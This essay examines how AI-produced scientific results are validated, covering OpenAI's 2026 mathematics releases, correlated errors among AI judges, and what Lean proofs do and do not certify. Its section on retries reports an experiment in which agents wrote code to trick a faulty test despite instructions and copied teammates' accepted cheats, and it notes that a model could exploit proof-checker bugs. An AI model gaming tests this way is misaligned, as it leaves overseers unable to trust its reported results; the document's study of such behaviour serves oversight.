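# Validating AI-Produced Science: When an Independent Check Is Enough, When an Expert Is Needed, and Who Answers for the Result

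## AI-produced results and the question of who can vouch for them

Validating a scientific result means establishing that it is correct by methods its field accepts. Mathematicians follow a proof line by line, experimenters repeat a measurement, and statisticians rerun an analysis on the same data. For most of the history of science, the people who produced results and the people who checked them had similar training and worked at a similar pace. But AI systems write proofs, run analyses and propose experiments faster than qualified people can read the output.

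AI systems differ in how much of the work they take over. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes assistants, which help with single tasks under close human direction; agentic systems, which plan and carry out computational research over many steps; and self-driving laboratories, where software chooses and runs physical experiments, then uses the results to choose the next ones. All of them make ideas easier to produce, but testing has not become easier at the same rate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) applies the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation, arguing that agents produce abundant conjectures but that refuting them still takes laboratories, institutions and time.

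### The October 2026 release

The largest case so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts into a public repository, nearly all of them written by one unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

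The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that the other two relied on the same construction. That left 719 manuscripts. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives the same figure and quotes the repository's statement that about 42% of the top-line results came with a formalisation in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. If each family has one top-line result, about 156 results have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems, and it revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

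Published accounts disagree about who caught the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. The commentator thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the three withdrawn manuscripts were in the part of the release without Lean proofs. One would expect this, since a sign error that breaks an argument should also stop a formal version from compiling.

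Specialists who tried to read the material made slow progress. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area. Seven struck him as relevant, and one had a Lean verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

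### A machine-written paper in peer review

The other case comes from machine learning, where no proof assistant can certify the main claims. King describes the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, as automating a computational workflow from the first idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026.

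In 2025, with the organisers' consent, Sakana AI submitted three machine-written manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

So an AI system can write a paper that human reviewers find acceptable for a workshop. This is real evidence of what the system can do, and slightly worrying for reviewing, but it is much weaker evidence that the paper was correct. Workshop reviewers judge the text and seldom rerun the code behind it. Workshops also accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana AI's own staff judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. One acceptance from three submissions is also too little data to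 estimate a success rate.

### Three questions that people run together

When a company announces that experts have checked a result, the announcement bears on three separate questions: whether the result is right, who is able to tell, and who is responsible if it is wrong. Listeners tend to hear a single reassurance covering all three.

A result is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The sign in the withdrawn manuscript was already wrong on 6 October, before anyone had noticed. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, the repository held many true theorems in October, but nobody could have said exactly which ones.

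Whether someone can judge a result depends on who they are and what tools they have. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it as unintelligible. One of the people best placed to vouch for the result therefore could not do so from the text, though this is not evidence that the proof is wrong.

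Accountability for a result means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain it, correct it, and bear the consequences of error. They can accept or decline this duty whether or not they are able to check the result. OpenAI fulfilled part of it by withdrawing the three manuscripts and attaching notices that explained the gap. The mathematicians who advised on the release were careful not to take on any of it. Their panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study, offers companies advice but states that each company is responsible for its own decisions. Three weeks later, it had become less clear who was accountable. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise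 groups to understand the new results. An author who publishes a theorem asserts that it is true, but it is less obvious what someone asserts by publishing data in the form of a theorem.

### Claims, artefacts and verdicts

Whether a result is right can be judged by a procedural check or by a domain expert. A procedural check is a test that follows rules fixed in advance and whose outcome does not depend on what the checker knows about the subject. Examples include redoing a sum, running a proof through Lean, and rerunning a script and comparing the numbers. A domain expert is a person whose trained judgement in a field has been shown to be accurate, through practice or testing.

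A second chatbot's opinion is neither an independent check nor an expert review. The *Information Age* article describes showing one of the high-profile results to ChatGPT, which called it a serious hallucination that nobody should circulate without a complete expert audit. ChatGPT did not apply a fixed rule to reach that answer, and no record shows how often its judgements of this kind are correct.

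Eigner and colleagues break every procedural check into three parts. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what comes out, for instance "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A good tool secures the step from artefact to verdict, but not the step from claim to artefact. The fidelity gap is the possible difference between the claim and the artefact.

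Their own trial run shows how small the gap can be. One test claim was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places, so the claim is false if its author meant "exactly 0.37" and true if the author meant "0.37 to two decimals". The software wrote a separate artefact for each reading, and Lean refuted the first and proved the second. Both verdicts are sound, but only the author knows which one applies to the claim.

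An invented example from school chemistry shows the expert's role. Suppose an AI system reports making aspirin with a yield of 84%. Yield is the mass of product divided by the most the starting material could have given. The report lists 2.00 g of salicylic acid, 0.50 ml of acetic anhydride (the liquid that reacts with the acid) and a final 2.20 g of white solid. Each gram of salicylic acid can give at most 1.304 g of aspirin, so 2.00 g can give at most 2.61 g, and 2.20 divided by 2.61 is 0.84.

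The claim here is that the reaction turned 84% of the salicylic acid into aspirin. The artefact is the calculation, and the verdict is that the calculation is correct. Anyone with a calculator can check it and will reach the same verdict every time.

A chemist would question the 0.50 ml of anhydride. Recipes for aspirin use several times that much, so that some is left over. Half a millilitre contains about 5.3 millimoles (a millimole is a fixed number of molecules), against 14.5 millimoles of salicylic acid, and making each molecule of aspirin uses up one molecule of anhydride. At most 0.95 g of aspirin can form, a yield of about 37%. The other 1.27 g of salicylic acid, also a white solid, would be left unreacted. The aspirin and leftover acid together weigh 2.22 g, almost exactly what the report lists as product. Either more than half of the "aspirin" is unreacted salicylic acid, or someone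 typed 0.50 instead of 5.0.

The chemist cannot tell from the page which is the case, but once the doubt has been raised, a test can settle it. A drop of iron(III) chloride solution turns violet with salicylic acid but not with pure aspirin, and someone who knows no chemistry can read the colour. The chemist's suspicion could also become a rule for next time, which would be to calculate the maximum yield from each ingredient and use the smallest. The person with the calculator vouched only for the division, and the chemist only for there being a reason to doubt the result, so nobody has yet agreed to answer for the 84%.

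### Two simple answers

Some people argue, with good reason, that a sound check makes the expert unnecessary. A check by fixed rules gives the same result whoever runs it, and is unaffected by a famous name or a persuasive style. It also removes the need to trust the AI. Eigner and colleagues point out that when finding a result and checking it are separate steps, an error by the untrusted finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. Experts are also sometimes wrong. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University drew on the literature and decades of experience to choose two existing drugs as candidates against liver fibrosis, while the company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, and two of the agent's blocked the scarring. This is one case, reported by the company that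 built the agent, but the test results did not depend on anyone's reputation.

However, much of what needs checking lies outside the artefact. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model formalised each argument in a Lean certificate. Experts then spent days on the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean could not detect this, because a formal theorem does not include the history of its ideas. In September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s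 approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. Exact checking covers even less outside mathematics. Eigner and colleagues classify most statistical and simulation results as only partly open to it, and empirical claims as not open to it until someone compares them with data.

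Others conclude the opposite, that no check replaces the expert. Somebody has to decide what to test and notice when a test doesn't address the claim that matters. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the record shows no error, and according to Eigner and colleagues, only a person who knows what the author meant will notice the mistake. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and catching one may take a scientist with deep expertise.

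Errors often do come to light this way, but relying on experts can't be the rule for every case, partly because there are too few of them. If each manuscript took one working week to referee, which is probably optimistic, the October release would occupy one referee for about fourteen years, and no referee knows all the fields involved. Relying on experts also leaves everyone else to decide whether to trust them. OpenAI's model has produced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework beneath much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. The company has left the proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced before they release it. Until they do, outsiders can only decide whether to believe the committee.

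For some claims, an expert would add almost nothing. Alongside the 0.37 example, Eigner and colleagues' run included the statement that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. That statement is hardly ambiguous and three different tools proved it, so a number theorist's signature would not make it more certain. Most research claims fall between that one and the aspirin example. For those, the value of a verdict depends on who produced it, and in August the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean certificates for them.

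## What makes a check independent

OpenAI's August certificates were only partly independent of the model that wrote them. Lean applied rules the model had not written. But the model chose the formal statements, so one misreading of a problem could have made both the proof and the certificate wrong.

A check can be independent in three senses. It is organisationally independent if the producer of the result does not employ, direct or pay the checker. It is informationally independent if the checker does not see information that could influence the verdict and uses criteria that nobody can change afterwards. It is statistically independent if it does not tend to fail on the same cases as the producer or another checker. How much a second check adds depends on its statistical independence. Organisational and informational independence protect against pressure and temptation, but they are fairly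 unreliable ways to prevent shared errors.

### Organisation and information

The organisational sense of independence comes from engineering. IEEE Standard 1012 (2025), which covers the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines all three. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means this organisation also controls the budget, so the developer cannot end an awkward inquiry by moving its funding elsewhere. NASA's *SWE-141* still requires all three for the software of its most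 important missions.

Complete separation is rare because it is expensive and delays findings. Developers and checkers often share compilers and simulators because a second set would cost too much. The Council advised checkers to test these tools separately, since a faulty one can hide the same error from both teams. The Air Force told the Council's committee that findings arrived later the further the checkers were from the daily work. Many projects therefore settle for a team inside the same company that reports to a different manager. The Council considered such teams prone to errors of omission because they share the developers' environment and culture. An AI company that audits its own model's results is in the same position.

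Informational independence depends on what the checker knows. In a blinded experiment, the person who scores the outcome does not know which samples received the treatment. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, used two related safeguards in a series of five studies that AI agents carried out from the question to the finished paper. A second model criticised the agent's five best candidate questions without seeing the agent's scores or its favourite. Fujimura also froze the system, recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, and registered in advance which runs would count. After seeing three of the results, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot run and drop the last planned run. The paper reports this as a deviation, and readers can judge how much it matters because they have the original plan to compare against.

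Withholding information can also weaken a check. Two outside AI reviewers received only the finished papers, without code or data, and gave them average verifiability scores of 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5. A reviewer with the full records had given every draft a 5. It makes sense to give reviewers the evidence and hide what could steer their verdict, such as the expected answer or the author's confidence.

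Each of the three kinds of independence can exist without the other two. Models from two rival companies share no management or funding, but they may read the same persuasive summary of a result and make the same mistake about it. Two students in one laboratory who weigh a sample without knowing the expected value or each other's reading have only informational independence. If they use the same miscalibrated balance, both can be wrong by two grams.

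Checking one's own multiplication by casting out nines illustrates statistical independence alone. The person adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 37 × 48 = 1776, the factors reduce to 1 and 3, whose product is 3, and 1776 also reduces to 3. If the person forgets a carry and writes 1676, the result reduces to 2, and the mismatch reveals the error. The same person did both calculations and knew the answer, but the check does not share the weakness that caused the error. However, swapping two digits to write 1767 still gives 3. Because the check always catches a single forgotten carry but never a swap, its independence depends on which errors the producer tends to make.

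### Two checkers and one error

Suppose that a result contains an error and two checkers look for it. Each misses it with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, a miss by one checker tells us nothing about the other. When r is 1, they always miss together. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

This follows from scoring each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The probability that both miss is the average of the product of their scores. That equals the product of their average scores, p², plus the covariance, which is r times the variance p(1 − p).

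If two checkers each miss an error with probability p = 0.1 and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have correlation r = 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. Once the first checker has missed the error, the second misses it with probability 10% in the first case and 55% in the second. Adding the second checker therefore reduces the chance of missing the error by 9 percentage points when misses are uncorrelated, but by only 4.5 when r = 0.5. For any p, correlation reduces the second checker's benefit by the fraction r.

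Two checkers who have never met can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose 90% of errors are ordinary and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each checker misses 55% of them. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of errors, but here both miss 3.25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

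Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same critical program separately and let the versions vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

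Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. For example, several programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Programs from Virginia also failed together with programs from Irvine, so working on different campuses did not make their failures independent. Extra versions may still help, since joint failures were rare, but the experiment shows that multiplying the programs' failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often they fail together.

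### Shared errors among language models

Developers train different language models on overlapping text, using similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

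Unlike r, this measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It matters when people check an answer by comparing it with another model's, because the comparison reveals a problem only if the answers differ, and a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Models from the same company gave more similar wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, whoever built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

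Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how such similarity affects a judge. Nine models marked the written answers of 39 others to hard questions, without an answer key. The researchers also measured how similarly each judge and the model it marked answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy. One large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, 67% correct. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the favouritism. Goel and colleagues also compared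 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer work measures r itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority counted as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

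effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

For nine judges and r = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Question difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

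Two other measurements from 2026 support the same conclusion. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports an average error correlation of 0.36 across a panel of 21 judge configurations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared a panel of small open models with three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

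| Measurement | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The two-checker formula predicts about the same ratio. With p = 0.08 and r = 0.56, two judges are both wrong on 4.8% of items instead of 0.64%, which is 7.4 times as often. The leading models were still much more accurate than the small ones. Each was right on about 92% of items, against 63% for the small models. The effective number measures only how much the extra opinions add, so a panel can score well on it and still be mostly useless.

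A low correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a group of judges prone to one bias failed together on up to 20% of items. The measured correlation between the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable. All of these studies use short questions with a recorded answer, and models' errors might coincide more or less often when they referee a forty-page proof.

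### When the producer can try again

So far each result has faced the check once. If a check wrongly passes a bad result with probability f, and the producer makes n independent tries, then

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a check has a 1% false-pass rate, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep the overall risk at 1% across a hundred tries, the check would need a false-pass rate of about 0.01%. A reader who sees only the successful attempt and hears that the check is "99% reliable" will be misled. Retrying is ordinary behaviour, for instance when a model resubmits a formal proof until it compiles.

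Real tries are seldom independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model answered each problem eight times, the automatic marker's errors on those answers had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for effective sample size, the eight attempts were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. A marker that misjudges one attempt at a problem will probably misjudge the others too. In the extreme case, where 1% of bad results pass every time and the rest never pass, a hundred tries at the same result carry the same 1% risk as one try. For a producer who retries blindly a hundred times, the risk therefore lies between 1% and 63%, the figure for fully independent tries.

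A producer who can see the check may not retry blindly, and then 63% is no longer the upper limit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade such tricks, and an honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. Working alone, agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then isolated the effect of a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not given it. The test was the same for both groups, so its false-pass rate depended on what the agents were told as well as on the test itself.

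Agents also learned to cheat from one another. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In the first experiment, each cheating agent wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. The agents failed in the same way because they had read the same record.

An AI reviewer that read the code, instead of only running the tests, did much better, approving 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway, though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid's setup made honest success impossible, which few real checks do, so the percentages shouldn't be read as everyday rates of cheating. The results are still good evidence for keeping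 some tests hidden from the producer and recording every attempt.

### Same family, same code

When one model reviews a paper written by another from the same family, informational independence is easy to arrange, because the reviewer can start in a fresh session without the author's notes. But the reviewer's errors may still be correlated with the author's. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two judges each miss 10% of errors, both miss 5.8% of errors when they are from the same family and 4.1% when they are from different families.

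Other measurements make the choice of company look less important. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found 0.40 among Google's models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. A reviewer from another company is a sensible default, since it costs little, but it should not be treated as fully independent. These correlations weaken a reviewer's approval as evidence but not its objections, because anyone can check a specific objection, such as a same-family reviewer's report of a wrong sign on page 12.

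Re-running the author's own code will catch invented numbers and copying mistakes, but it will repeat any error in the code itself. This is true even if a rival laboratory does it with its own staff and money, and without knowing what the answer should be. For errors in the code, r = 1 and the formula reduces to p, as if there had been no second check.

Fujimura's five studies show that re-running an analysis can reproduce its numbers and still miss faults in the paper. An OpenAI model wrote the studies, and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another family, reviewed them. The reviewer re-ran every first draft and reproduced the reported numbers, but the main faults were in interpretation. One draft claimed that satellite data helped to match similar wetlands, but in the planned control tests, scrambled data had changed the results as much as the real data had. The OpenAI model had written a rule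 beforehand for qualifying its claim if this happened, then ignored the rule in the abstract. The reviewer found this by comparing the claim with the plan, and the OpenAI model withdrew the claim.

A check can share data with the method it tests, just as it can share code. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent planned to calibrate and test its method on the same land-use map, so a mistake in the map would have counted as a success in both steps. The critic model objected, and the agent switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer later found that the declarations were serving as both the ground truth and the audit labels.

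### Human experts share errors too

A defender of AI reviewers can reasonably reply that human experts are not independent of each other either. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all human. Five referees trained in one school may have different employers and read a paper without knowing its author or each other's views, yet still accept the same unjustified step because their teachers did. Adding a sixth referee from that school would help little. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, the psychologist Molly Crockett compares such uniformity to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Crockett worries that AI tools will replace varied human thinkers, but the argument applies equally to a discipline with one dominant school.

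In Kohli's rough comparison, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. This probably overstates the humans' independence. The majority of the same crowd defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. Kohli also drew labels from the pooled responses instead of following individual annotators, which hides any personal habits they had in common. And sorting sentence pairs is not expert work, so the figures don't necessarily apply to referees.

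The better argument for adding a person to a panel of models is that people probably make different mistakes from the models, however much people resemble one another. In the closest measurement, which compares two kinds of model, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07 on average. Suppose a leading model is wrong on 8% of items. If it is paired with a similar model (r = 0.56), both are wrong on 4.8% of items. If it is paired with a small model that is wrong on 34% of items, both are wrong on about 3.6%, by the version of the formula for unequal error rates. The much less accurate judge therefore leaves fewer errors undetected. But it also wrongly disagrees with the leading model on about 30% of all items, and somebody has to look into each disagreement. Such a checker is useful for flagging possible errors, but it should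 not have a vote on the answer.

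## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a more reliable checker than any panel of AI judges because it applies fixed rules of logic rather than judgment. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, which produced the certificates in OpenAI's releases, works this way. Of all procedural checks, this one should be the most likely to replace an expert.

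### How the kernel checks a proof

The kernel contains a short list of rules for deriving one statement from others. For example, it can use them to check a proof that 0 + n = n for every number n. Lean defines addition by two equations: n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The first is not the same statement as 0 + n = n, which needs a proof. When n is 0, the first equation gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + m = m for some number m, the second equation gives 0 + (m + 1) = (0 + m) + 1, which equals m + 1. The rule of induction then gives 0 + n = n for every n. The kernel checks each step against the rule that the proof invokes and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't match.

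People rarely write proofs at this level of detail. They use search programs or an AI model to fill in the steps, and the kernel checks all of the output. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones, then any theorem that passes is true, whether a person or a random-text generator wrote the proof and however many attempts it took.

Anyone who relies on Lean has to trust this argument's premises, the first of which is the axioms. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, two about when things count as equal and one a form of the axiom of choice. A proof can also contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof, or a command that accepts the output of compiled code, so the reader must trust the compiler too. Anyone can search for these. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, reports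 that the main files for OpenAI's ten August results contain no placeholders, added axioms or such commands.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. An AI model that tries thousands of proofs might find one, and would then get a false theorem accepted every time. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) asked how to verify large AI proofs and pointed out that the usual checks miss many possible exploits. The usual safeguard against kernel bugs is to export the proof and run it through a second checker that other people wrote. Rute also asked whether the theorem statement means what it seems to. A faulty definition, or notation redefined unnoticed in the code, can replace a famous conjecture with a statement that is easy to prove.

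The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with an internal version of Claude. The formal version runs to about 17 million lines. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, and separate checkers validated the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose it. To be sure that the hypothesis is true, a reader has to understand one short statement and the definitions behind it, but doesn't have to read the 17 million lines.

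### Computer proofs before AI

Mathematicians argued about computer proofs long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand configurations, which a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could read such a proof through and see that it was right. In his view, anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on a kind of experiment, because they had to trust that the computer had run correctly.

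Georges Gonthier later proved the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, which answers part of the objection. Readers no longer have to trust a program written for this one problem, only a small kernel that many people have examined and used. Whether the machine ran properly is still an empirical matter, but so is whether a referee read every page of a long proof properly, and machines are usually better at this kind of checking.

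Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different criticism in the same year as Tymoczko. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. Formal proofs that programs were correct, they said, would be too long and dull for anyone to do this, and so would earn no real confidence. They also observed that no formal method can check the step from people's informal requirements to a formal program.

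The best test of their first claim is the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain, but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005. Hales wanted more certainty and had already started a project to formalise the proof, which his team finished in 2014. The formal proof settled a question that the social process had not, which is the opposite of what De Millo and colleagues predicted, though their remark about the informal step has held up much better.

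Leading mathematicians came to want such checks for their own work. In December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked for a machine check of a theorem he thought might be his most important, as Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) recounts. The main obstacle was labour. A formal proof is usually much longer than the written one (specialists call the ratio the de Bruijn factor), and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the well-known formalisations needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. AI has removed most of that labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. However, a volunteer who translated a proof by hand also had to read it closely, and when a model translates it, possibly nobody has read it that closely.

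### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean certificate published with a paper doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*.

Their simplest example is the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have accepted a false factorisation.

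They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. An operation N takes the slope of a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F and its derivatives up to order m. The two versions of the lemma are:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

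Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of the wave at frequency k is at most a constant times |k|^−(m+4). Inverting N multiplies this by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions such a series converges whenever the exponent is larger than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs five. The paper's bound therefore seems right, but it rests on this short calculation, which Lean did not check.

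In a second mismatch, the paper and the Lean proof reach different bounds by different arguments. The paper uses a published theorem about certain integral transforms to estimate how much the pressure contributes near the edge of a large region. The Lean proof needs only a more elementary fact about the same transforms, and its bound has an additional term. Bastounis and colleagues say that neither bound can easily replace the other.

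Neither mismatch undermines the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses the Lean versions of both bounds. The mismatches do mean that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee the written one, though Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A mathematician can safely cite the theorem, but one who borrows the four-derivative lemma for another problem is relying on a passage that no machine has verified.

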